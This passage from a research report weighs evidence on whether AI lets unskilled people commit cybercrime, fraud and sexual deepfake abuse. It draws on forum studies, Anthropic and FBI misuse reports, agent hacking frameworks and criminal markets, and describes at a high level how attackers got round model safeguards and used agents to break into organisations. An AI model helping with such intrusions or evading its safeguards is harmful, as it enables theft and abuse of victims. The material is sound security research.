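Most of the evidence on how criminals use AI against real victims comes from criminal forums and from the companies and agencies that investigate attacks. Forum posts suggest that AI changed little up to the end of 2025, but investigators' reports from 2026 describe much more serious use.

### What forum users said up to the end of 2025

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, searched for AI-related words in a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. Many of these threads had little to do with AI, because the search terms included ordinary words such as "model" and "prompt". Software sorted the threads into 122 topics,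 and the researchers judged only 11 of these to be about AI. None of the 11 drew more than 100 new threads in a month. These counts are somewhat too low because the software left many threads without a topic.

The researchers then read 3,203 of the threads and noted recurring themes. They picked 300 at random and another 300 to cover the range of topics. An AI model picked the other 2,603 as likely to concern "vibe coding", which means having an AI write software from a description in ordinary language. About a fifth of the model's picks were irrelevant, but they still tilted the sample towards people using AI to write code, which should have made it easier to find beginners who had succeeded.

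Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of such beginners. Most of the people who benefited could already program, and they used chatbots to save time on routine tasks such as understanding error messages, often for a legitimate job or a hobby. One user warned that someone who doesn't understand code won't know which part has broken or how to ask the chatbot to fix it. The researchers also found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new vulnerability.

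Beginners got more out of ready-made scripts than out of AI. Forum members sell these scripts, or give them away once they become less effective. Their availability limits how much AI can help beginners, because a chatbot that writes a passable program is a big help to someone who would otherwise have to write it from scratch, but not to someone who can copy one that already works.

Chatbots marketed for crime were a disappointment. Most of the discussion about them was speculation and requests for free access, and the apparent developers of one product admitted that a buyer could do as well or better with ChatGPT. From late 2024, users also complained that ways around the safeguards of mainstream models were hard to find and soon stopped working. Safeguards, as well as a lack of skill, therefore probably explain some of the beginners' poor results.

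AI was more useful for spam, social media bots and simple fraud. Forum users filled websites with generated articles to earn advertising money, sold generated e-books, and used AI to produce messages and images for romance scams. Each article or message earns very little, so these schemes relied on automation long before ChatGPT. The schemes still took a lot of manual editing and account management with AI, and some brought in only a few hundred dollars a week. AI also hurt some of these businesses. Google's AI summaries took visitors away from spam websites, and romance scammers complained that potential victims were talking to chatbots instead.

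The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike (2026) reports a more alarming 89% rise in AI-enabled attacks for the same year. The two findings are compatible. An 89% rise could take AI's share of attacks from 1% to 1.9% or from 40% to 76%, and it doesn't measure whether AI made the attackers more successful. CrowdStrike's customers also face professional groups that don't need to ask for advice on an open forum.

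### Why better code made little difference

Hughes and colleagues argue that programming was not the bottleneck in most cybercrime. Criminals already had plenty of working code, and they spent much of their time running servers, dealing with customers and getting money out without losing it to the police or other criminals. AI agents might help more with administration, but the researchers found almost no discussion of using them this way and no market for tools that would do it.

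They also doubt that chatbots will replace forums as a way of learning to hack. Newcomers want company, status and a sense of belonging as well as instruction, and some forum members were annoyed by AI-written posts because they had come to talk to people. Communal tacit knowledge plays a similar role in weapons programmes. However, people who prefer learning alone from a chatbot have less reason to visit a forum, so a forum is a poor place to look for them.

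Hughes and colleagues describe two possible futures. In the milder one, "Vibercrime", AI helps skilled people work a little faster and lets in more beginners, who produce a glut of unreliable tools. Crime stays organised much as it is now. In the more extreme one, the "Stand-Alone Complex", one person runs a "crime-gang-in-a-box", with AI agents doing jobs that now take several specialists. They concluded that even the milder scenario might overstate what had happened by the end of 2025, and their main advice to governments and companies was "don't panic".

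They also suggest that AI may affect cybercrime most through the job market. If AI puts many programmers out of work, some may turn to fraud, which would increase the number of skilled criminals even though AI hadn't taught them their skills.

The study's weakest point is that it has to draw conclusions from what forum users don't discuss. People who have found a profitable use for AI may keep it to themselves. The researchers reply that a working method would bring its owner prestige and customers, so at least some people would have advertised one. But they also interpret a steady fall in threads about AI-written articles as a sign that the technique worked so well that people no longer needed to discuss it, so a lack of discussion can mean either success or failure. However, article-writing began with a burst of threads in which users shared strategies and reported success, and the researchers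 saw nothing similar for hacking.

*AI in the underground*, by the security company Sophos, covers forum posts into the spring of 2026 and found that people still lacked basic know-how. Users asked one another for help with everything from set-up and access to using AI in attacks. From January 2026, Sophos also saw more offers to hire or team up with AI specialists, which suggests that the skill was in demand and not everyone had it. But people who had no trouble with the set-up would have had little reason to post about it, and Sophos notes that some criminals may be experimenting quietly.

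### Who were the attackers in Anthropic's cases?

Anthropic can see what people do with its models even if they never mention it on a forum. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In the section on hacking, Anthropic claims that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The news site CyberScoop took this to mean that AI had removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals.

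One way to check the claim is to ask what the people in each case could already do:

| Attackers | Skill or experience before | What they did with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies, whom Anthropic links to a known state group | Professional espionage | Targeted more than 20 organisations and automated much of the work |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | The group has a record of large data thefts | In one case, took login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours |
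| A Russian-speaking criminal | Earlier break-ins at hotel-booking and financial technology companies | Attacked about 30 AI companies in about four days |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | The two studied computing, and one had interned at a security company | Targeted about 50 organisations and searched for new vulnerabilities |
| A lone French-speaking political activist | Not stated | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |

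The two undergraduates were not novices. They were studying at a school of computer and communication engineering, and one, a former intern at the security company Sangfor, was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another Chinese company. Their case has attracted attention because it sounds as if AI turned ordinary students into elite hackers. CyberScoop describes an "exploit foundry run by Chinese undergraduates", but Anthropic identified only two of the operators as undergraduates.

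Still, the group's results were impressive for people at that stage. It found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. AI probably let the students do work that normally requires more experienced specialists, but we don't know how much of it they could have done without AI or how skilled their colleagues were.

The French-speaking activist is the best candidate for a very large gain from AI. This person attacked political parties, media organisations and think tanks, exploited a previously undocumented flaw on at least four websites, and built a search engine for tens of millions of leaked personal records. Anthropic presents this as a case of AI turning "low-level" activists into advanced attackers. But Anthropic gives no evidence of what this person could do before using AI, and an experienced programmer with a political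 cause would fit the description just as well. The case does show one person doing work that would once have taken a team.

In the ShinyHunters cases, AI supplied some of the know-how the attackers lacked. Anthropic says they often didn't understand the systems they had entered and left the AI to work out where the valuable data was. Without AI, an intruder would need experience with many kinds of network to do that. Even with AI's help, one attacker carelessly exposed the address of a server used in the attacks, along with several passwords and access tokens.

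Humans also chose the targets in these operations, reviewed what the agents had stolen and decided how to make money from it. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step, so more autonomous attacks are not necessarily more harmful.

Anthropic's cases outside hacking also mostly involve people with relevant skills. In four cases involving conventional weapons, the users were writing software for hardware they already had and understood. One group in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and went back to the AI within hours to ask what had gone wrong. The five biology cases involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim they meant harm.

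The report's section on propaganda shows that AI can achieve little when it improves a step that was not the bottleneck. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites. Most of those that Anthropic examined attracted little visible interest from real readers. The propaganda that reached the most people did so through state radio and television, which already had an audience.

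Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. This selection would leave out beginners who tried to hack a school and failed, even if there were thousands of them, so we can't use the cases to estimate what share of attackers are skilled.

A separate Anthropic analysis comes closer to providing a denominator. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concludes that the dividing line between low-risk and high-risk users is "no longer technical skill but orchestration". If orchestration means dividing an operation among tools and agents and keeping them on course, it is a form of operational know-how, and users still need skill, though a different skill from before. The analysis covers only people Anthropic caught, so it misses anyone who used another company's model or ran one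 privately.

### Attacks with free agent frameworks

An agent framework for hacking is ready-made software that directs AI agents to attack a target the user names. Several are free to download, and attackers seem to have adopted them quickly during 2026. In April, Google said that mass attacks run entirely by agents had not yet been widely observed, according to *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026). ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a later Google report on attackers who used agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. Google had still not seen an attack that was autonomous from start to finish, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*.

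*The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026), an Axios article, collects several warnings that followed in November. The FBI said some attackers had gained privileged access to an organisation less than three hours after first targeting it. CrowdStrike saw one group target more than 200 organisations in 11 days. Palo Alto Networks counted 25 operations by Chinese-speaking hackers against at least 19 organisations in August and September. Google reported an intrusion into the US aerospace sector, and its chief threat analyst said some firms that help victims recover were turning cases away. Amazon found attackers stealing access to AI models and using it for more attacks.

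Some of these numbers are counts of attempts, not break-ins. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that the group CrowdStrike was tracking planted malware at nine of its 200 or more targets, or under 5%. In another case, the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says that a compromised software supplier gave attackers access to more than 2,250 customer accounts, but The Hacker News, describing Microsoft's findings on the same attack, says that the agents *tried* to sign in to that many. A low success rate matters less to attackers when attempts take little effort, though, and nine victims is still a lot for one campaign.

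An attack's speed is also weaker evidence that AI contributed than it may seem. CrowdStrike found that in 2025, before these warnings, criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to another. Sabin also mentions an attack that infected about 178 major websites in less than a day, apparently without AI.

The FBI says the framework enables people with "minimal technical expertise" to run complex attacks on many targets at once, but the groups that investigators have named are experienced. Microsoft attributes the attack on the software supplier to a group aligned with the Chinese state, and CrowdStrike attributes the campaign against more than 200 organisations to another group based in China.

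This pattern may partly reflect how investigators work. They often identify a group by recognising its methods or infrastructure from earlier attacks, and a newcomer has no earlier attacks. The named attackers would therefore be mostly experienced even if many of the unnamed ones were not. The FBI says a variety of people have used the framework, including thieves who took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

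Many people have got the framework running. Its developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies kept circulating. The Hacker News cites a count of 8,427 control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to security researchers, and one person can run several. Even so, the count suggests that set-up was no longer much of an obstacle for people with some technical ability.

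The US cybersecurity agency CISA has investigated attacks of this kind on government bodies and critical infrastructure, but has not said how many there were or how many succeeded. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, reports CISA's conclusion that the attackers use the same methods against the same vulnerabilities as before, but work faster and against more organisations. So far, the frameworks seem to have saved attackers labour more than they have enabled new kinds of attack. On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) extended the bureau's warning from one framework to the whole class. In the campaigns documented by then, people still chose the targets and supervised the agents.

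### The preparation behind the Binance theft

The largest theft of the autumn depended much more on patience than on automation. In late October, hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) gives the company's account of how it happened:

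- **June:** An employee on the team that manages Binance's digital wallets downloaded a tampered piece of software. Binance later replaced the computer and changed the passwords.
- **September:** A second engineer interviewed for a job that did not exist, and even had an online meeting with the supposed company's chief executive. The engineer then downloaded malicious code.
- **20 October:** The attackers used a compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems.
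- **29 October:** They moved 233 million units of one cryptocurrency out of Binance in four minutes.

Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, adds that the hackers kept useful information from the June break-in about the engineer and other developers. Replacing the computer therefore did not undo the damage.

In this account, the AI tool first appears nine days before the theft, after more than four months of other work. It may have been essential then, but it belonged to the victim, and the attackers could use it only because they were already inside. Most of the earlier work was deceiving particular people. AI can help with that, for example by writing a convincing job advertisement, but someone still had to decide whom to approach and keep the plan going after Binance replaced the first computer.

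The attackers may also have benefited from repeated attempts. Binance says it stopped 57 other North Korean attempts in 2026. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and they were independent, the chance of at least one success in 58 attempts would be about 69%. A state-backed organisation can keep trying for a year, while most amateurs would probably run out of money or interest.

This is only one case, and an unusually large one. A thief who wants a few thousand dollars from a badly protected small business doesn't need to invent a company and interview its staff. AI may already be enough for that kind of crime, which is also much less likely to make the news.

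### Novices, or skilled groups working faster?

The forum study and the company reports differ on how much criminals have gained from AI, but in both, most of those who gained already had relevant skills or experience. On the forums they were mostly people who could already program, and in the company reports they were mostly spies, established criminals and people with technical training. Neither source includes a well-documented case of someone with no relevant background using AI to carry out a serious attack.

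But both kinds of evidence have biases that could hide such people. Evidence from open forums leaves out private groups and anyone who learns alone. Company reports over-represent large, successful operations, which beginners are less likely to run. Hughes and colleagues point out that security companies have an incentive to present a few experiments as a major trend. AI developers have mixed incentives, because a report of misuse shows both how powerful a model is and how it can fail.

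The sources cover different periods, which probably explains much of their disagreement about the size of the gain. The forum data end in December 2025, before the models that solved RAND's hacking challenges came out and about seven months before the framework in the FBI's warning did. But dates can't explain all of the disagreement, because the forums were missing the most advanced users even before those releases. In November 2025 Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group already running largely autonomous attacks, at a time when Hughes and colleagues could find hardly any discussion of agents on the forums.

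The growing number of attacks doesn't necessarily mean there are more attackers. If one group can target 200 organisations in 11 days, a few dozen experienced groups could produce a very large increase by themselves. An influx of beginners would produce the same increase, but we would also expect more first-time offenders among the people police arrest, more attackers who break in and then don't know what to do with the data, and more careless mistakes.

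So far, most of the gain seems to have gone to people who already had some skill. They are working faster and attacking more targets, and some are doing things they couldn't do before. This last group matters most for the claim that know-how limits misuse. There are many more computing students with internships than veteran state hackers. If AI has lowered the skill needed for a serious attack from the veteran's level to the student's, far more people can now carry one out, even if a complete beginner still can't.

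It is less clear why complete beginners are so hard to find, since RAND's re-test suggests an agent could do much of the technical work for them. They may be failing at steps RAND did not test, such as choosing a victim and collecting the money. They may be afraid of prison or uninterested in crime. Or they may be succeeding against small targets, in attacks that nobody investigates.

Researchers could narrow this down with existing data. They could rerun Hughes and colleagues' search on posts from 2026, which would separate the effect of newer tools from the effect of looking at forums. AI developers could also take a random sample of the accounts they ban for hacking, estimate from the conversations how much each user already knew, and report how many got into a real system. Repeating this every few months would show whether successful users were becoming less skilled.

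## Can missing skill simply be bought?

People who want to commit a computer crime can pay someone else to do the parts they find too hard. If enough of an operation is for sale, a lack of skill holds back only those who also lack money or contacts. In that case, AI adds one more source of skill to a market that already had many.

### From tools to services

According to Hughes and colleagues, computer crime in the 1980s was the work of a few fairly skilled people who built their own tools. More newcomers arrived in the 1990s and used tools others had written, often without understanding them. Many of the tools on sale were hard to use, so a second market developed in helping customers set them up and run them. As the tools improved, their producers found it more profitable to sell tools and support together as a service.

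This is cybercrime-as-a-service, the sale of parts of a computer crime to buyers who could not produce them. The difficult set-up still existed, but the supplier now did it once for many customers. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the EU police agency's yearly assessment of internet crime, describes several kinds of broker, or paid intermediary:

| Broker | What the buyer gets | What the buyer no longer needs to know |
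|---|---|---|
| Access broker | A working way into an organisation's network | How to break in |
| Ransomware supplier | Software for locking up a victim's data, and a site for publishing stolen files | How to write the software and run the servers |
| Attack-for-hire site | A flood of traffic that can knock a website offline | How to control large numbers of machines |
| Infrastructure seller | Servers, phone numbers or accounts that don't lead back to the buyer | How to stay anonymous |
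| Money launderer | Spendable money | How to hide where it came from |

These businesses can be large. In October 2025 police arrested seven Latvians who had rented out phone numbers from about 40,000 SIM cards. Europol says that people used the service to create more than 49 million online accounts.

Ransomware suppliers usually work with "affiliates", who carry out the attacks and split the ransom with the supplier. Some suppliers accept almost anyone. One leading group lets affiliates keep 80% to 85% of each payment, which suggests that people able and willing to carry out attacks are harder to find than software. Competition among suppliers could also explain the large share, since Europol counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025.

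### Knowing what to buy

The argument that markets make personal skill less important is that a buyer can replace technical knowledge with "knowing what to buy", as *Plug and Prey?* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) puts it. *Understanding the economy and social organization of the underground market for cybercrime*, a research project's description of its work, likewise says that cybercrime markets let people with limited technical skill commit sophisticated crimes.

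A purchase can also remove a bottleneck. In the four-step example at the start of this report, the weakest step succeeded one time in ten and the whole operation succeeded about 5% of the time. If the attacker could buy that step from someone who succeeds nine times in ten, the overall chance of success would rise to about 45%. A chatbot's advice would have to be extremely good to raise it as much.

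The argument depends on the difficult steps being for sale. Van Wegberg and colleagues tested this by studying eight anonymous online markets between 2011 and 2017. They listed the parts that common kinds of cybercrime require, used software to sort about 44,000 listings, and estimated sales from customer reviews.

Most of the parts were on sale, but few sold well. Parts for use in further crimes brought in a little over $8 million in six years. Listings for "cashing out" accounted for more than 90% of that, while malicious software earned only about $58,000. The researchers found no listings for three of the parts, including "customer service", which for a ransomware gang means guiding victims through the payment.

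Even the figure for cashing out overstates how much skill was for sale. The biggest groups of listings in that category offered card numbers and guides to making money. Someone who buys a stolen card number doesn't have to steal it, but still has to turn it into cash. Van Wegberg and colleagues also point out that buying a guide is not the same as having someone else do the job.

The FBI estimated that ransomware took in more than $1 billion in 2016, about 500 times what these markets earned that year from selling parts for further crimes. If anyone could assemble a ransomware business from purchased parts, those profits should have attracted many new buyers. Sales grew, but far too slowly to suggest that this was happening, so van Wegberg and colleagues concluded that some critical parts were still hard to buy.

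However, anonymous markets suit simple, one-off purchases. The study did not cover subscriptions, deals between people who met on forums, or affiliate programmes, which ransomware suppliers rely on heavily. More parts are for sale now. Europol describes suppliers that negotiate ransoms for their affiliates, and one that analyses stolen data and writes scripts for threatening phone calls. This looks very much like the missing "customer service", although affiliates may already have been able to get it privately in 2017.

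### Cheated buyers

A buyer who lacks technical skill also has trouble telling whether a seller has any. *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (Herley and Florêncio, 2009) argued that this made the open chat channels where criminals then traded a "market for lemons". The economist George Akerlof used that term for a market in which only the seller knows the quality of the goods.

They illustrate the problem with a simple model. Suppose quality, q, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Sellers will accept any price above q, and buyers who know the quality will pay up to 1.5q, so every item could find a buyer. But if buyers can't see the quality, a price of p attracts only sellers whose goods are worth less than p, so the average quality on offer is p/2. Buyers will then pay at most 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is always less than p, so nobody buys anything.

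Real criminals did keep buying, but Herley and Florêncio think cheats took a large share of the money. In one of their examples, a stolen card number costs $3.50 and a genuine one lets the buyer steal $35. If buyers expect to double their money on average, only one number in five can be genuine. These inputs are guesses, but there was plenty of evidence of cheating. In one channel, 22% of the posted card numbers failed a basic arithmetic check, and some phishing kits contained hidden code that sent the stolen passwords back to the kit's seller.

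Low prices also suggest that sellers can't do the next step themselves. Nobody who could easily take $2,000 from an account would sell its details for 50 cents. Herley and Florêncio infer that the goods on open markets are easy to acquire and hard to turn into money. Criminals with good opportunities keep them or share them with partners they already trust. This leaves the open market to newcomers, people without better partners, and those who hope to cheat these two groups.

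Later markets reduced the problem by publishing reviews and holding a buyer's payment until the goods arrived. Van Wegberg and colleagues counted more than 564,000 transactions, so these markets had not collapsed the way the simple model predicts. But reviews work best for standard products that many people buy, and are less useful to someone who needs a program written for one particular target. Europol adds that the people who run the markets often disappear with their users' money.

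Buying skill therefore takes some skill. Suppose an operation needs three purchased parts, and for each one an experienced buyer has a 90% chance of picking a seller who delivers, while a newcomer has a 50% chance. The experienced buyer gets all three parts 73% of the time and the newcomer 12.5%. If the newcomer can afford a second try at each part, the newcomer's figure rises to 42%. Money can partly make up for poor judgement, but only if the buyer can recognise a bad purchase and has enough left to try again.

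### Who puts the parts together?

Someone still has to choose a victim, make sure the parts work together and respond when one fails. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on how many people do this. They examined eight years of posts by 50,761 accounts in nine fraud communities on a darknet forum, and divided the communities into six stages, from technical tools to laundering.

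Roughly 72% of the accounts posted about only one stage. Just 89 accounts (0.18%) took part in all three of the later stages (forging identities, defrauding banks and laundering money) and at least one earlier stage. These accounts are the most likely to belong to people who could organise a whole fraud. But the count is rough, because one person can use several accounts and most accounts posted too little to show what their owners could do.

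Sundriyal and colleagues also conclude that the people who discuss defrauding banks are largely separate from those who discuss laundering, but the two groups overlap more than we would expect by chance. The communities have 2,065 and 3,478 members, and would share about 140 accounts if people joined at random. They actually shared 259. The paper's model of chance predicted 892, but it predicts almost the same number for communities of very different sizes, so it seems to ignore how small these two are. The overlap may be larger than chance because people who commit fraud also have to get the money moved.

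Hiring other people also makes an attacker easier to catch. When police shut down a cryptocurrency-laundering service in November 2025, they seized more than 12 terabytes of data. Europol says the most secretive ransomware groups are harder to identify partly because they buy few services, so they are less likely to appear in records that police seize or insiders leak. Those groups write their own software and carry out their own attacks, which a beginner can't do.

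### What police takedowns did to supply

Takedowns have hurt particular suppliers much more than they have reduced the overall supply. Van Wegberg and colleagues found that closing whole markets had only modest effects on the trade in cybercrime parts. Europol's more recent cases are mixed:

| Target | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|
| A large drug market, closed in June 2025 | Two other big markets shut down, but a new one opened in July with about 42,000 listings and had 64,000 by the end of November |
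| A leading ransomware supplier, disrupted in 2024 | It tried to return in 2025 with limited success, and someone leaked its data |
| Two linked ransomware groups, four of whose suspected members police arrested | Both became less active |
| A pro-Russian group that floods websites with traffic, which lost over 100 servers in July 2025 | Its activity fell, then quickly recovered |

Ransomware attacks rose steadily in 2025 despite these operations, but they might have risen faster without them. Police can also use what they seize to protect people. In the case of the two linked groups, they warned more than 400 companies about current or imminent attacks. The drug market is the weakest evidence, since listings are not sales and drug dealers may find new customers more easily than sellers of hacking services.

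Takedowns may do more to damage trust than to remove sellers. Europol reports that markets now close too quickly to gain many users, and that mistrust is widespread. Sellers have less time to earn a reputation, so buyers find it harder to tell good sellers from cheats. Experienced criminals can turn to people they already know, so the mistrust probably hurts beginners most.

Van Wegberg and colleagues suggest that police target the parts of a criminal operation that are hardest to buy instead of closing whole markets. One example is guiding ransomware victims through a payment, because paying ordinary employees for this would be difficult to do anonymously. Arresting a supplier matters more when there are only a few. But the list of scarce parts would need regular updating, because suppliers have since begun to offer some of them and AI may be able to provide others.

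### The trade in AI for criminals

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, sellers began to advertise chatbots for crime. *Malla* (2024), an early study of these products, describes how sellers put a simple interface on either a mainstream model, used in breach of its developer's rules, or a freely available model without restrictions. Customers could then ask for malicious code or phishing emails without setting up a model themselves.

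Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, looked at the market again in the first seven months of 2025. They read 163 discussions by 1,661 contributors on 21 forums. The discussions mentioned 27 AI products for criminals, but only six came up more than twice. Some forum users were looking for one product that another user dismissed as "very marketing to attract newbies".

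Help Net Security's article on the study, *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, reports that many of the products gave customers a mainstream model through another company's interface. Some soon disappeared, and buyers worried that sellers were recording their conversations or stealing their data. This is the lemons problem again, because customers can't see which model they are using or who else can read their conversations.

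Some people were paying for help instead of a product, which is more relevant to the know-how claim. One user offered $120 an hour to anyone who could recommend suitable models and help set them up. People would be unlikely to pay that much for set-up help if they found the work easy. Others offered to run models for customers without the right hardware. Tool support had become a business in much the same way decades earlier.

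The study by Dupont and colleagues doesn't show how common such deals were, because they selected discussions about misusing AI. They also acknowledge that an unknown number of the posts came from security analysts posing as criminals. Skilled users may also have kept their best methods private. The study is better evidence of what people were trying to sell than of what customers bought or whether it worked.

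Its data also end in July 2025. Capable models and agent frameworks have since become free to download, so a chatbot that only writes phishing emails is worth much less to a buyer. Skilled help and access to the strongest models may now be worth more, particularly as developers tighten safeguards and ban accounts.

The trade appears to have moved in this direction. By 2025, one seller was offering accounts with a $250-a-month AI subscription for $80 each, and Amazon has since found attackers stealing such access themselves. ReliaQuest, a security company, says an effective AI hacking tool is expensive to build and still unreliable, which is why much of the criminal market sells access to existing models instead.

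### Will agents replace brokers?

An attacker has to decide whether to make or buy each part of an operation. Van Wegberg and colleagues apply an economic theory that predicts people will buy standard parts from strangers but make unusual ones themselves or with partners they trust. AI agents make it cheaper to produce both kinds of part without other people's help. An attacker who uses an agent instead of a stranger is also unlikely to be cheated or to deal with an undercover police officer, although the company that provides the model may notice what the attacker is doing.

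Agents are most likely to replace brokers in work done entirely on a computer. If agents could break into real, defended companies as cheaply and reliably as they now break into practice networks, an attacker would have much less reason to pay an access broker.

Other services depend on people and physical things. Europol describes criminals travelling to countries with looser rules to buy SIM cards in bulk and smuggling them to the places that house the equipment. Fraudsters also need people to withdraw cash. An agent might organise some of this work, but it can't carry SIM cards across a border. Of the 1,102 mentions of AI that Sundriyal and colleagues found across the forum, only three were in the community for defrauding banks and five in the one for laundering. Their data end in January 2026, before the agent frameworks spread, so the numbers may be higher now.

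Brokers can also sell AI agents or use them in their own work. Ransomware suppliers have started adding AI features to attract affiliates, and one seller in the study by Dupont and colleagues offered to set up an AI system that telephones victims. An access broker with good agents could break into more companies and charge less for access to each one. This matters for the know-how claim because AI can then help unskilled people who never use it themselves. Most of the gains from AI so far seem to have gone to skilled criminals, but some of those criminals sell their services to beginners.

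Market data could show which effect is stronger. If agents are replacing access brokers, adverts for access should fall even as break-ins increase. If brokers are using agents, more access should be for sale at lower prices. Dupont told Help Net Security that researchers could also track how many criminal products are advertised as using AI, but warned that "advertising does not mean adoption". Europol is unclear about how far adoption has gone. It says that criminals have begun using agents capable of running entire operations, but elsewhere it describes such agents as a developing threat.

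### Why biology is different

Nobody appears to have documented a comparable open market in the skills needed to make a biological weapon. Private arrangements could exist without leaving a public trace, but there are good reasons to expect such a market to work badly.

Cybercrime services have many customers, who buy repeatedly and can pay with what they steal. Sellers therefore have a reason to standardise their products, and buyers can learn from one another's reviews. But very few people want a biological weapon, and using one would not normally make money. A buyer without expertise could hardly tell whether the goods were genuine, and both sides would have to worry that the other was working for the police.

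The work is also hard to turn into a standard product that a group could buy once from a stranger. Even between two Soviet sites, transferring production of an anthrax weapon took years and needed help from the original team. A group can recruit a trained scientist instead, as Aum Shinrikyo did, but anyone it approaches may report it.

Biological skill can be bought legally. Some companies make DNA to order, and contract laboratories run experiments for customers who lack the staff or equipment. Honest researchers use these services to avoid doing difficult work themselves, and someone with bad intentions could use them for the same reason. Many suppliers therefore check who a customer is, whether the customer has a legitimate reason for the order, and whether the material could be dangerous.

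These checks matter because a customer's inexperience doesn't prevent harm once a skilled supplier agrees to do the work. For the parts of a biological project that outsiders can do, safety depends more on how carefully suppliers check their customers than on what those customers know. A legitimate laboratory has reason to check, since it could lose its reputation or face prosecution if it helps the wrong person, but a criminal broker has little reason to turn away a paying customer.

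## What happens when a difficult set-up becomes an easy product?

Someone who hires a specialist still has to find one, pay them and trust them. Packaging removes that trouble too, by turning a process that needed skilled set-up into something an unskilled person can use. The clearest example is the sexual deepfake, an image or video that uses AI to show a real person naked or in a sexual scene without their consent. People have made these since 2017, and for years it took suitable hardware, a lot of tuning and patience. By the end of 2025, anyone with an account on a large social network could ask for a sexualised picture in one sentence.

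### Paying someone who knew how

Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, studied the site when it was the largest open one of this kind, before it closed in 2025. They collected its public records in October and November 2023, when it held about 43,000 videos of some 3,800 people, nearly all of them women. Visitors had watched the videos more than 1.5 billion times, and the site had roughly 611,000 public profiles, but only 1,880 accounts had uploaded any videos.

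The forum discussions are better evidence that making the videos was hard than the small number of uploaders, since most people on any video site only watch. Members struggled to collect enough pictures of the target, to work the software and to get a powerful enough computer. About half of the threads in the sections on sexual deepfake videos were about troubleshooting. Newcomers could learn, since half of the answered questions got their answer within about three and a half hours, but they had to want it enough to keep asking.

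Others paid sellers to make the videos. The researchers found 830 public requests offering money, 96% of them for sexual videos. Buyers named the target and sometimes described the scene they wanted. Sellers' advertised prices averaged $87.50, and the prices people discussed ranged from $1 to $1,500. One of the site's moderators warned buyers that nobody could do good work for $10 to $50. The $1,500 figure was another moderator's guess at what a film-effects professional might charge for a scene too complicated for the AI of the time. These prices come from only 58 posts, because most haggling was private, so they are a better guide to what sellers asked than to what buyers paid.

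The site's rules allowed only celebrities as targets. Even so, one buyer who lacked the skill to make a video requested one of someone they described as their partner, and apparently received it within a week.

### From downloads to websites

Tuning is tedious, but one person can do it for many others. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied image models that people had customised to depict a particular person and then shared. On one model-sharing site they counted 34,439 of these, with almost 15 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. The models came from 2,804 accounts, an average of about 5,300 downloads per account, and one account had uploaded 975 of them. The researchers also labelled about 2,100 models from two sites by hand, and 96% of these depicted women.

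We can't tell from downloads how many people used the models or what they made. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, and judged each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the 34,439 models "sexy". The share intended for sexual images may be higher, because the site banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to hide that purpose.

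Someone who downloads a model still has to get it running. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the technologies behind these images, therefore separates the models from the "interfaces", the websites and apps that make a model easy to use. In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) examined 20 such websites in July 2024. Customers needed no technical or photo-editing skill. At the sites' cheapest paid levels, an image cost between 6 cents and $1, with an average of 31 cents.

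One of the 20 sites passed the customer's order to a human "expert", who used AI tools to fill it. It charged $20 an image, about 65 times the average for the automated sites. A single site gives only a rough idea of how much cheaper skill becomes once someone has built it into a product. We don't know how the results compared, because Gibson and colleagues would not upload anyone's photograph and so could record only what the sites advertised.

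Five of the sites also sold access to their systems, for $92 on average, to people who wanted to open their own site, so the owner of a new site, like its customers, didn't need to know how to build a model. Similarly, a ransomware affiliate doesn't need to write ransomware. Eight of the sites paid promoters a share of the revenue from new customers. In an article for USENIX, a computing association, the researchers describe the trade as what happens when potential "is turned into a product".

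### Why do people still ask others?

People still commission deepfakes, even with images at 31 cents. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) studied "bounties", rewards that users of a model-sharing site offer for custom work. It found 321 requests for deepfakes, 289 targeting women and 31 targeting men. But it classed only 24 as sexual or otherwise unsafe for work, so many of the requesters may have wanted something other than sexual images.

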